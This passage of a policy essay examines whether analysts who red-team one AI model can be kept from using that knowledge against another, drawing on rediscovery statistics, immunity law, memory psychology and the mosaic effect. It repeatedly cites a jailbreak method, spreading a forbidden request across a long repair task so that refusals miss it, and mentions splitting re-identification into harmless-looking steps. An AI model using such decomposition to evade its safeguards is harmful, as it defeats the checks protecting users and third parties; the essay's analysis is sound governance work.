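The overlap looks larger to someone who has already found a flaw. The models made 143 finds (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), and in 43 of them, or 30 percent, at least one other model found the same flaw. This is the relevant number for the analyst, who needs to know how likely another searcher is to find what she found. Samba's figure also rises when counted this way. If a third of the bugs have at least two reports, at least half of all reports describe a bug that someone else also reported.

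Some flaws are also much easier to rediscover than others. *PROBE* (2026) ran the model GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on code with known bugs. Another model had a 5 percent chance of finding a bug that Luna missed every time, and an 87 percent chance of finding one that Luna found all nine times. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that the AI system of the researchers' own company, AISLE, had discovered. The best model rediscovered 65 of them in four passes, though the researchers had told the models which files to examine. When the models also got a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none.

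Very different search methods can also find some of the same bugs. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared Google's AI bug-finder with its fuzzer, a program that feeds software many generated inputs until something breaks. Their findings overlapped by 25 percent in six months of actual bug reports but by roughly 60 percent in dedicated experiments. Groß notes that comparing reports tends to understate the overlap, which is another reason to think RAND's method gave low numbers.

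A rate of 6 percent a year is therefore probably much too low for flaws that AI finds easily, though it may be about right for obscure ones. All of this evidence concerns bugs in ordinary code, and weaknesses in AI models could behave differently. Other testers might well think of spreading a forbidden request over a long task, but they are less likely to find the exact wording that got past one model's refusals.

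### How much an exploit should raise suspicion

Suppose an inspector at the agency initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the analyst will misuse what she learned. Her new team then produces an exploit based on the same weakness. If she misused her knowledge, the chance of such an exploit appearing was 0.8. If she didn't, it could appear only through rediscovery, with probability r. By Bayes' rule, the inspector should now believe that

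P(misuse, given the exploit) = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × r).

If r is 0.06, this is 0.08 ÷ 0.134, or about 60 percent. If r is 0.5, it is 0.08 ÷ 0.53, or about 15 percent, even though the inspector has seen the same exploit in both cases.

| Chance of rediscovery (r) | Where a figure like this comes from | Suspicion after the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Ablon and Bogart, one year | 60% |
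| 0.13 | Herr and colleagues | 41% |
| 0.30 | Echo's three models, per find | 23% |
| 0.50 | Samba's duplicates, per report | 15% |
| 0.80 | as likely as under misuse | 10% |

The published rates are only stand-ins for the chance that one particular team finds one particular weakness, and they cover different periods and kinds of search. But the table shows how quickly the evidence weakens. In the last row, the exploit is as likely without misuse as with it, so it gives the inspector no reason to change her mind.

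To be 95 percent sure after a single exploit, she would need r to be below half a percent. If rediscovering one weakness made the team no more likely to rediscover another, two such exploits would be enough at r = 0.06, but she would need eleven at r = 0.5. Ablon and Bogart's 90-day rediscovery rate was 0.87 percent, so an exploit that appeared within three months of the analyst's arrival would raise her suspicion to 91 percent, assuming misuse would still have produced it with probability 0.8.

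The inspector can get a better estimate than a rate borrowed from Samba by having an AI system that has never seen the defensive files attack the foreign model many times, and counting how often it finds the weakness. If it finds the weakness in every run, the team's story is plausible, but if it never does, the exploit looks much more suspicious, though a human team might have been cleverer than the AI.

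### Making the agency prove where it got an exploit

When the evidence is this ambiguous, whoever has to prove the case will usually lose. American criminal law has dealt with a similar problem by placing the burden of proof on the party that holds the information. Prosecutors can force a witness to testify despite the constitutional right against self-incrimination if the government grants him immunity. Usually, the government then cannot use his testimony, or anything derived from it, to convict him, but it can still prosecute him with other evidence. If it does, it must prove that this evidence didn't come from what he told them.

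In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that once a witness shows he testified under immunity, prosecutors have to prove that their evidence came from a source independent of his testimony. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that even this protection was too weak, because only the government knows how it obtained its evidence, and an honest prosecutor cannot be certain that nobody in a large organisation drew on the testimony.

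*United States v. North* applied the rule to what witnesses remember. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran and the use of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Television networks broadcast the hearings live. The prosecutors had put a barrier around themselves by sealing the evidence they already held and taking care not to hear what he said, but many of their witnesses had watched him. A jury convicted North of three offences in 1989.

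In 1990 a federal appeals court in Washington set North's convictions aside. It held that the government uses protected testimony if that testimony has shaped or refreshed a prosecution witness's account, even if the prosecutors never heard any of it. The trial judge had to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. Prosecutors could meet their burden by showing that a witness had given the same account on the record before hearing North. In 1991 Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and an important witness, told the trial court that North's testimony had coloured his own. The prosecutor then dropped the case.

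In *United States v. Allen* (2017), a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the government could not meet its burden with a witness's general denial that compelled testimony had affected him. By that standard, the analyst could not clear her team by sincerely saying she had put the transcript out of her mind.

Suppose the agency accepted a similar burden and had to show where an exploit came from before using it against a model resembling one it had tested. This is feasible for a flaw. Dated notes might show that the offensive team knew of the flaw before the analyst arrived, or that people who had never spoken to her or seen her files found it independently.

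Low-cost AI search makes such proof easier, though it also makes misuse harder to infer. The agency could have an AI system with no access to the defensive files search the foreign model, and log everything it found. But it would have to run the search before the analyst contributed anything, because the test in *Kastigar* is where the evidence actually came from, and a later search would show only where it could have come from. Somebody also has to give the system a target. If the analyst suggests trying long repair jobs, the search uses her knowledge, much as the list of files helped the models in HoF-Bench.

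The rule is useful only if the agency has to meet the burden with an actual source rather than statistics. If r is 0.5, the inspector's suspicion is only 15 percent, so an agency allowed to use statistics could say that misuse was unlikely without producing any documents.

The burden is harder to meet for more general knowledge. A team could perhaps document where a method came from, if it kept good notes or could cite published research. It could not document that none of an analyst's skill came from three weeks with an unreleased model, because some of it did. Knowledge of dead ends is a problem in criminal law as well. American courts disagree about whether *Kastigar* covers "non-evidentiary" uses of testimony, such as a prosecutor's decision to drop a line of inquiry.

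Someone would also have to demand the proof. A defendant knows that he is on trial and can demand a hearing, but a developer would seldom learn that an agency had attacked a foreign model, and Executive Order 14409 gives developers no right to sue. An inspector inside the government would have to require the proof before each operation, while refusing permission could still prevent it. The agency would then sometimes have to give up exploits because it could not prove that its people had found them honestly, even when they had.

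## Whether people can set aside what they have learned

The argument's third premise is that analysts can't leave what they have learned out of their work, even if they want to obey the rule. If they could, an agency would not need to prove where its exploits came from. Psychologists have run many experiments on similar problems, mostly with students and mock jurors but also with sitting judges.

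### Four meanings of "putting it out of one's mind"

If the analyst says she has put the weakness out of her mind, she could mean four things. She may have *forgotten* it, so that she can't recall it when she tries. She may be *suppressing* it, keeping it out of her thoughts while she works. She may remember it but *not be influenced* by it, like a judge who has read an illegally obtained confession and acquits because the other evidence is weak. Or she may *not disclose* it to anyone.

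A purpose limit requires that the knowledge does not influence her work, which is what simulated ignorance means. The other three don't guarantee this.

Suppression may even backfire. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an experiment in which researchers told students not to think of a white bear. The students reported thinking of one more than once a minute, and trying to suppress the thought made it more frequent later, when they no longer had to. One explanation is that people have to keep a thought in mind to check whether they are avoiding it. An analyst who keeps asking herself whether she is using the trick with the repair job would have the same difficulty.

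### Forgetting on instruction

People can forget on instruction to some extent. In *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, Bjork and Bjork (1996) showed students lists of words, one word at a time. Halfway through a list, they signaled the students either to forget the words so far or to keep remembering them. The students then read the second half and tried to recall the words they still had to remember.

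Learning the first half of a list normally makes the second half harder to recall. When students got the signal to forget the first half, this interference disappeared, and they recalled the second half about as well as when the first half had contained no words. In earlier studies, students also recalled far fewer of the "forgotten" words when researchers unexpectedly asked for them.

An experiment with 48 students added a less direct test of memory. The students saw words with some letters missing and filled in the gaps with any word that fitted. They completed 81 percent of the fragments for words they had been told to remember, 74 percent for words they had been told to forget, and about 26 percent for words they had not seen. The difference between 81 and 74 percent was not statistically significant. The instruction to forget made words harder to recall deliberately, but having seen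 them still helped the students almost as much on a task that did not ask them to remember anything.

The interference could also return. In another experiment, 18 students took a recognition test on the second half of each list before trying to recall it. When the test included four of the 16 forgotten words as wrong answers, the forgotten half interfered with their recall again, about as much as if they had never tried to forget it. The fragment task also contained forgotten words but did not have this effect. Bjork and Bjork concluded that the interference returns only if the words reappear in a task that makes people think back to when they learned them.

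An analyst who attacks a foreign model similar to the one she tested would probably be in this situation. She would find its refusals familiar and wonder where she had seen them before. Learning word lists minutes earlier is very different from doing three weeks of security work, and filling in "dolphin" is much simpler than choosing an attack. But the experiments show that a person's failure to recall something is poor evidence that it isn't influencing them.

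### Judges who ruled evidence out

Courts often ask people to ignore what they know, and many people assume that judges do this better than jurors. Wistrich and colleagues tested this assumption on 265 American judges at five training conferences. The judges decided short invented cases. For each case, one group read only the admissible evidence, while another also read information the law required them to ignore. In most of the cases, the judges first ruled on whether that information was admissible, and the researchers compared those who had excluded it with those who had never seen it.

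| What the second group learned | Decision | Judges who didn't know | Judges who had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff had asked for $175,000 to settle | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The plaintiff had asked for $10 million to settle | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff had privately told his lawyer facts that sank his claim | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
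| The sexual history of a woman who reported an assault | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| The plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use against a defendant | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a disputed police search had found | Upheld the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession obtained after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

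The information changed the judges' decisions in the first five cases (the settlement case had two versions), though the effect of the old convictions was only marginally significant. It had no detectable effect in the last two cases.

The prosecutors' promise is the closest of these to a purpose limit. A drug offender agreed to help prosecutors if they promised not to use what he revealed against him. He then revealed that he had helped his cousin make methamphetamine and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend often tried it. The prosecutors broke their promise and asked for a longer sentence, but 13 of the 15 judges refused. Those 13 still had to choose a sentence within a range of 78 to 97 months. Only six of them chose 78 months, while all 12 judges in the comparison group who stayed within the range did.

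So the judges enforced the promise and then apparently let the information affect the sentence anyway. Nobody could have seen this from a single case file, because 85 months is an ordinary sentence within the range. The researchers could see it only because they had a comparison group, which an agency would not have for its analyst. The range still limited the damage. If the judges had openly accepted the prosecutors' request, the range would have risen to between 151 and 188 months.

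A third of the judges who heard the plaintiff's conversation with his lawyer ruled it admissible. The researchers left them out of the comparison, so the judges who remained may have differed from the average judge. This is a smaller problem for the broken promise, where the researchers left out only two of 15 judges, and it does not affect the settlement demands, which the judges did not have to rule on.

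Wistrich and colleagues concede that in some cases the judges may have been able to ignore the information but preferred what they considered a just result. They find this hard to believe when the information was a settlement demand, since a judge would need an odd sense of justice to award an injured man less because he had offered to settle for a small sum.

### When people succeed in disregarding information

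The two successes are harder to explain, but the judges may have been slightly influenced in these cases too. The samples were large enough to reliably detect a big effect but not a small one. In the search case, for example, the researchers had an 87 percent chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points but only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points.

The successes, if real, have several possible explanations. Judges see many disputed searches and may decide them by rules of thumb, such as never accepting an officer's claim to have smelled drugs as sufficient, which leave less room for other information to influence the result. Appeal courts are also more likely to overturn a wrongful conviction or a bad ruling on a search than a damages award, so the judges may have been more careful in those cases. In the confession case, they may have sensed that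 the confession was affecting them and demanded stronger evidence to compensate. A judge who did this would meet the behaviourist definition of obeying a purpose limit but not the cognitive one.

People who try to compensate for what they have learned can overcorrect. In some studies, mock jurors who were told to ignore damaging evidence treated the defendant more leniently than jurors who had never heard it. An analyst who avoids every attack that resembles her old findings would also overcorrect, since she might have tried some of those attacks even without the findings.

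In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, even when jurors were told to ignore it. The effect that remained after the instruction was small but robust, according to a passage quoted in *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025). For evidence against the defendant, instructions were least effective when the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence had been obtained illegally.

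In one experiment that Wistrich and colleagues review, people's ability to set evidence aside depended on why they were told to. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave students a weak murder case, and 24 percent convicted. When the case included a wiretap recording of the defendant incriminating himself, 79 percent did. When the judge excluded the recording because the police had no warrant, 55 percent still convicted. The students ignored it completely when he excluded it because nobody could make out the words, which gave them a reason to think it was uninformative. The conviction rate was then 24 percent, the same as without the recording.

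The analyst has no such reason, because her rule forbids her to use information she knows is true, relevant and useful. According to the same review, people find it easier to disregard information when they can reach a sound decision without it, when it isn't vivid or emotional, when they aren't busy with other demanding tasks and, above all, when they have reason to doubt it. An analyst who is stuck on a difficult target and knows a trick that works meets hardly any of these conditions. A good explanation of the rule might make her more willing to obey it, but it can't make the trick seem unreliable.

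### The curse of knowledge

To simulate ignorance, the analyst has to work out what she would have thought without the information. People are bad at this even when they have no reason to cheat. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber asked 51 business students to predict eight companies' 1980 earnings from reports written before the year's results were known. They then showed other students the same reports along with the actual earnings and asked them to guess the first group's average prediction, paying a dollar for each guess within 10 percent.

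The second group should have ignored the actual earnings, because the first group had not seen them. Camerer and colleagues measured how far they failed with a number w:

guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's average prediction.

Suppose the first group predicted $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00. Someone who ignores the $4.00 completely guesses $3.00, so w is 0. Someone who assumes everybody could foresee the result guesses $4.00, so w is 1. A guess of $3.40 gives a w of 0.4.

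When students who knew the actual earnings guessed the first group's predictions, their guesses were on average too close to those earnings. Students who did not know the earnings made no systematic error, so the extra information had made the informed students worse at the task. Neither payment nor feedback removed the bias. Overall, 13 students who learned the right answer after each guess did no better than 19 who did not.

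Two groups of nine students traded certificates in a market where the certificates' value depended on the first group's predictions. Their guesses after trading showed about half as much bias as those of students working alone. The less biased students traded slightly more often, which may have given the others useful information. They also seemed to know that they were less biased, since the students' estimates of how they ranked against one another were fairly accurate. This is some evidence that people can tell when they have failed to set knowledge aside, although the researchers asked for the estimates only after the experiment, when the students had seen their results.

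The same bias would affect the analyst's account of her own work. Once she knows that a weakness exists, it will probably seem easier to find than it was, so she may sincerely believe that she or her new team would have found it anyway. Her estimate of r, the chance of rediscovery in the earlier calculation, will therefore tend to be too high. An inspector who has read the defensive report may well make the same mistake, which is another reason to estimate r with an AI system that hasn't read the report.

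### Mistaking a memory for a new idea

People also lose track of where their ideas came from. Psychologists use the term *cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism, for presenting another person's idea as one's own without realising that one has met it before. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy demonstrated it in 1989. According to an account on a Southern Methodist University blog, they had groups of four take turns naming items in categories such as sports and musical instruments, until each person had contributed four per category. The participants then tried to write down their own contributions, and then four new items for each category. Three quarters of them claimed at least one item that someone else in the group had named, and most listed at least one old item as new.

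Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a lower figure for the same research, reporting that people took credit for others' ideas in 3 to 9 percent of cases. This is compatible with the higher figure, which counts people rather than answers. Someone who gives 16 answers, each with an 8 percent chance of being another person's idea, will take credit for at least one such idea about 74 percent of the time. An analyst who tries hundreds of attacks has many more chances to make this mistake.

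Later researchers found the effect with other tasks. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles, then tried to recall which words they had found and to find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, and the rate depended on how long they waited and how thoroughly they had processed the words. Searching a puzzle resembles searching a model for weaknesses more than listing sports does, because the answers are already there to be found. This also makes the result harder to interpret, since a person who repeats the computer's word may have remembered it or spotted it independently.

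Working on an idea makes its origin harder to remember. In the two studies in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, participants who had improved other people's ideas were twice as likely a week later to recall those ideas as their own. But they were no more likely to offer them as new solutions. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, concludes that the most plausible explanation is that people remember an idea but lose track of where they got it.

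An honest analyst can obey a purpose limit only if she recognises which of her ideas it covers, and time may make that harder. Bjork and Bjork describe experiments by Larry Jacoby and colleagues in which people read a list of names clearly labelled as not famous. A day later, they were more likely to judge those names famous than names they had not read. The names still felt familiar, but the readers had forgotten why. Bjork and Bjork speculate that information people have tried to forget may sometimes influence them more than information they remember, because they can no longer identify its source and correct for it.

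### Which knowledge fades, and how fast

The best evidence against the premise is that people lose knowledge they don't use. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people learn by doing the work and cannot fully write down. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, that skill would disappear. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it, even with the documents.

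If that is right, a stolen design file is less useful without the designer's judgement, which a thief can't copy. But the process that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe takes about a generation and affects a whole profession. It requires designers to stop designing and eventually retire. The analyst who moves to an offensive team, by contrast, keeps her skill in practice by attacking models every day.

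The three grades of knowledge therefore probably fade at different rates. None of these studies measured these rates for security work, so the following is an inference.

- **Flaw.** The exact wording that got past one model's refusals is arbitrary detail, and she may lose most of it within weeks or months unless she uses it. She might still recognise it, or reconstruct it when a similar model responds in a familiar way.
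- **Method.** "Spread the request over a long task" is short, meaningful and easy to remember. It could easily last for years, and she may forget where she learned it long before she forgets the method itself.
- **Skill.** Her sense of where refusals fail would weaken if she left the field. While she keeps doing similar work, it will probably improve, and the part that came from the restricted model will become harder to separate from the rest.

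A delay before offensive work could make someone forget the details of a flaw. It would do much less to make them forget a method, and it would weaken their skill only if they spent the delay doing something quite different. Forgetting therefore helps most with knowledge of specific flaws, which a developer can already deal with by fixing the model.

### From judges and students to analysts

None of these experiments tested security analysts. The judges are the best substitute because their job includes ignoring inadmissible evidence. The groups of judges averaged between seven and 14 years on the bench, and the researchers found no sign that experience made them less susceptible. An earlier experiment that Wistrich and colleagues cite found that inadmissible evidence influenced judges about as much as it influenced ordinary adults. Training and a sense of duty are therefore unlikely to make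 analysts immune.

The judges were answering questionnaires, though, and a real case would have given them more evidence, more time and a stronger motive to be careful. The analyst has a reason to be careful, since she might lose her job for breaking the rule, but her new team wants the attack to succeed. She has also spent three weeks with the information, whereas the judges had read only a paragraph or two.

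The analyst's task also differs from a judge's, because she decides where to look rather than weighing evidence that other people have put in front of her. A slight hunch about where to start can save her days, so an influence that would barely change a verdict could matter a great deal in her search. But a team could leave less to her hunches by fixing the order of its attacks before she joins, much as a rule of thumb may have protected the judges in the search case.

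Some of the judges did not trust themselves to ignore what they had heard. Several wrote on their questionnaires that they would withdraw from the case involving the lawyer's conversation, and one added and ticked a box labelled "recuse self". Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who has overseen settlement talks should not decide the case. They also warn that judges may be unable to tell which information they can safely ignore, so relying on them to withdraw voluntarily is not enough. American courts have reasoned similarly about lawyers who cannot compartmentalise what they learn from an opponent's secrets.

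People can sometimes set aside what they know, particularly when they doubt the information or follow a fixed rule, so the premise as first stated, that they cannot, is too strong. In the juror studies, the influence that remained was small on average. The evidence supports the narrower claim that someone acting in good faith can refrain from deliberately using what she knows but cannot reliably prevent it from influencing her without her noticing. If the analyst promises not to repeat the trick from the transcript, the agency can reasonably believe her. It should not rely on a promise that the transcript will have no effect on which attacks she tries first, because she cannot tell whether she is keeping it.

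## How harmless pieces combine into sensitive knowledge

So far the analyst has remembered something the rule plainly covers. Suppose instead that she never found the trick with the repair job, and left the agency knowing only a few details it had checked and considered harmless. She remembers that the model's refusals depend mainly on the latest message, that the model summarises its progress during long jobs, and that these summaries leave out earlier requests. None of these details is a weakness by itself, but together they suggest that someone might get a forbidden request past the model by spreading it over a long job. Combining separately harmless facts into a sensitive conclusion is called the *mosaic effect*, and the argument's fourth premise depends on it.

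The mosaic effect differs from a leak, which exposes information that was already sensitive on its own. If the analyst had posted the transcript online, that would have been a leak. The mosaic effect also differs from *re-identification*, which means linking data to a named person, such as working out which patient an anonymous medical record describes. The two can overlap because people often re-identify data by combining clues. But one distinctive clue may be enough to identify someone, and the conclusion drawn from a mosaic need not be about a person.

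### The mosaic effect in American secrecy law

American agencies have mostly used the idea to justify withholding documents. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records, with exceptions for secrets. In the 1970s two people used it to ask who had worked on MKULTRA, the Central Intelligence Agency's research on controlling human behaviour. The CIA named the 59 institutions that had agreed to be identified, but withheld the names of 21 others and of all the individual researchers.

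In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that the agency's director could withhold "superficially innocuous information", such as the names of the researchers' institutions. A statute protected the researchers as "intelligence sources", and the Court accepted that someone familiar with the project could often deduce their names from their institutions. It said judges should defer to the director, who knows "the whole picture" as they do not. The sensitive conclusion here was a person's name, so the case also concerned re-identification. In another of the Court's examples, which did not involve re-identification, if the CIA revealed that it subscribed to an obscure Eastern European technical journal, it might no longer be able to use the journal as a source.

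The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classifying national security information, allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" (section 1.7(e)). That relationship must meet the usual standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

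Some specialists think this is a mistake. Quist (1991), a classification officer at the government's Oak Ridge site, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that if unclassified items add up to a secret, officials should have classified at least one of them. He called this the "keystone" principle and compared it to holding back a key piece of a jigsaw puzzle. Classifying only the finished collection protects very little, because an adversary can collect the unclassified pieces as easily as the government can. Quist accepted that officials could classify a collection if the person compiling it had added something sensitive, such as an expert judgement.

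*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a case Quist discusses, shows why the choice matters. A reporter asked for resource ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation treated a single unit's ratings as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the whole set. The trial court ordered the Army to release it, noting that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have spotted such an attempt early and refused, and an appeals court ruled for the Army. By then the Army had changed its regulation to classify each unit's ratings, as the keystone principle would require.

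In its reply, the Army assumes that somebody compares all the requests. If 168 people wrote to different offices, perhaps no official would notice what they were collecting.

### Five reports and 1,024 settings

Suppose a system has ten two-position switches, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. The system is weak in exactly one setting, and to an outsider all are equally likely to be that one. Five teams each publish a report giving the positions of two switches in the weak setting, and no two reports cover the same switch. Two switches have four possible combinations, so each report rules out three quarters of the remaining settings. After k reports, 1,024 × (1/4)ᵏ settings are left.

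| Reports read | Settings left | Chance that the first attempt succeeds | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 512.5 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.4% | 128.5 |
| 2 | 64 | 1.6% | 32.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 6.3% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

It is hard to say which of the five reports gave the secret away. If an attacker can keep trying, the first report they read reduces the number of attempts needed by 384 on average, and the fifth by only 1.5. But the fifth matters most to an attacker who gets a single attempt before the defenders notice, because it raises the chance of success from 25 to 100 percent, and any of the five reports could be the one read last.

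Quist defended his principle by arguing that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage, and any number of zeros still adds up to zero. The table shows why damage doesn't add up this way. One report alone is almost useless to an attacker with a single attempt, but all five guarantee success. Keeping one report secret, as Quist could suggest in reply, would leave only four settings, which an attacker could probably try in minutes. To leave 64, a reviewer would have to hold back three of the five, and people who need the reports to protect their own systems would lose most of the information.

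Under Executive Order 13526, someone who writes a new document from classified sources must copy their markings onto it, much as Policy Zones copies purpose labels onto derived data. The five teams have no such markings to pass on, so someone has to notice that the conclusion is sensitive and give it a new label. An authorised official could do this if the analyst wrote the conclusion down. If she only worked it out in her head, the official would have no document to mark and might never learn of it. An outsider who drew the same conclusion from the published reports could probably publish it, since the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it.

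Each team that checks its own report finds 256 settings still possible and can reasonably release it. Only someone who sees all five reports before publication, or who reviews the last one knowing the other four are out, would have reason to refuse. The example doesn't include such a person, and real organisations often don't have one either.

A purpose label works better if the pieces already carry it. Suppose the analyst read two of the reports during her restricted review and the other three from public sources. Simulated ignorance would require her to plan as if she had read only the public ones. She would then have 16 settings left to try and need 8.5 attempts on average. If she succeeds on her first attempt, an auditor can calculate that an expert without the restricted reports would have done so about 6 percent of the time. The auditor can calculate this only because the example specifies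 what she has read and what each report rules out.

### A privacy budget for databases

Computer scientists can keep an account of this effect for some databases. Under *differential privacy*, a database adds random noise to its answers so that no answer depends much on any one record. Let M be the procedure that produces an answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible answers,

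P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding someone's record to the database can make any particular answer at most 1.105 times as likely. When the database gives two answers, each with its own noise, the two factors multiply to give e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The ε values therefore add, a result known as *basic composition*. The database's owner can set a total budget for ε, subtract each answer's ε from it, and refuse further questions once it runs out. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.1 per answer, the budget runs out after ten answers.

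Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain patient's record is in a hospital's database. One answer can raise this to at most 52.5 percent, and ten can raise it to at most 73 percent. After fifty answers, the limit is 99.3 percent, which is almost no protection. The database's owner can see how much has already been released and refuse the next answer. The five teams had no reviewer who could do this. A similar count for the switches would start at ten and drop by two with each report. Even a reviewer who released only yes-or-no results would need to keep count, since ten well-chosen answers would reveal the whole setting.

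Differential privacy limits how much the answers can change someone's odds, whatever that person already knows, and this is a great strength. But the limit applies only to what this database adds. Someone who is already 90 percent sure because of gossip could reach 96 percent after the same ten answers, and the owner would not know that she had started at 90. If a second hospital holds the same patient's record and has its own budget of 1, she can query both and use a total of 2, unless the hospitals track her queries against a shared budget.

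Differential privacy also protects individual records, but the analyst's most valuable knowledge is a general pattern. Suppose the agency stores the results of 1,000 long repair jobs, and the model gave way in 400 of them. With an ε of 0.1, the standard mechanism adds noise that typically changes this count by about ten. The answer would still show that the method works about 40 percent of the time, without revealing whether any particular job had failed.

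Nobody could keep a similar account of what the analyst knows. The agency has no list of what she knew when she arrived, so it could not set an opening balance. It also could not assign a fixed value to each new piece, because the same report leaves one possibility for someone who has read the other four and 256 for someone who has read none. Finally, the agency could not reliably keep the next piece from her, because a colleague might mention it over lunch or she might read it in a newspaper.

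### AI systems that combine scattered information

Combining scattered clues used to take a skilled person a lot of time, which gave many secrets some protection in practice. AI has made this work cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per search.

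This was re-identification, and people who link to their own LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than people trying to hide. But the agent still had to narrow down many possibilities using individually weak clues. Lermen and colleagues think AI mainly lowers the cost of this work, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested the mosaic effect more directly. In 119 invented scenarios, several AI agents each held one harmless table, and another agent questioned them one at a time. For example, one table matched customer numbers to names, another listed purchases, and a third listed insurance claims. The questioning agent could combine the answers to infer that John, who had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, was monitoring himself for a heart condition, though he had not been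 diagnosed with one.

The researchers compared several ways for the agents to decide whether to answer.

| How the agents decided | Sensitive questions refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31–39% in two of the models | 64–76% |
| Each agent inferred what the questioner wanted | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents pooled their histories and voted | 86–90% | 66–70% |

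Pooling gave the best balance. Each agent could see what the questioner had already asked the others, and a single vote against answering was enough to refuse. This is roughly what the Army said it would do with requests for individual units' ratings. A real attacker would probably succeed less often than the questioner, which already had a correct plan for combining the answers. But the agents could also see all of the questioner's queries. If it had bought the list of purchases elsewhere, their shared history would not have shown that it had the list.

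*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that controls on individual steps are least effective against leaks that arise from combinations. The analyst's trick works because of the same weakness, since each part of her request looks harmless when a model evaluates it separately. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier researcher who got past an AI system's safeguards in a similar way, by dividing the re-identification of people into harmless-looking tasks.

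*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra et al., 2026) calls a harm "compositional" if each step is lawful by itself, the harm requires all the steps, and the result breaks the rules of the setting the information came from. In the paper's example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about her past diagnosis. She tells a chatbot that she is afraid the cancer will return. Later, the chatbot helps her fill in an insurance form and, from its memory of that conversation, mentions regular hospital visits and a health-related career break. The insurer's software never receives the diagnosis but still rates her as a higher risk.

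KC and colleagues argue that a reviewer who saw only one of these steps would find nothing wrong. But the chatbot's memory feature stores what she said as a record, so its makers could label it "health advice only" and block its use on insurance forms. The researchers recommend that chatbots keep and enforce such limits.

### Mosaic claims that nobody can refute

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, points out that the mosaic theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. In 2005, David Pozen published the first detailed study of how American agencies used that argument in FOIA cases. He considered the theory "essentially valid", according to the abstract reprinted on freegovinfo.info, but thought that agencies and courts had applied it too broadly and in ways that nobody could disprove.

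In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen explained that a requester can hardly disprove an agency's claim that some unknown adversary might combine a document with other information in some unknown way. An agency could make the same claim about almost any document. The requester's position is even worse after *CIA v. Sims*, where the Court suggested that merely explaining why information must stay secret could help a foreign intelligence service.

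Pozen's most extreme example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which a court let the government close all "special interest" deportation hearings to the public and the press without considering each one individually. He knew of only one FOIA case that the government had lost on a mosaic claim, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter had asked how often the FBI used search warrants without immediately telling the people concerned. The government argued that the figures would help adversaries avoid such searches, but the court examined this argument for itself and found it too weak.

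Judges seem to demand little of agencies in secrecy cases generally. Perlin (2020) examined FOIA cases in which agencies withheld classified information, whether or not they made mosaic claims. Courts upheld the secrecy claims 76.2 percent of the time despite substandard government submissions, and the quality of a submission had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

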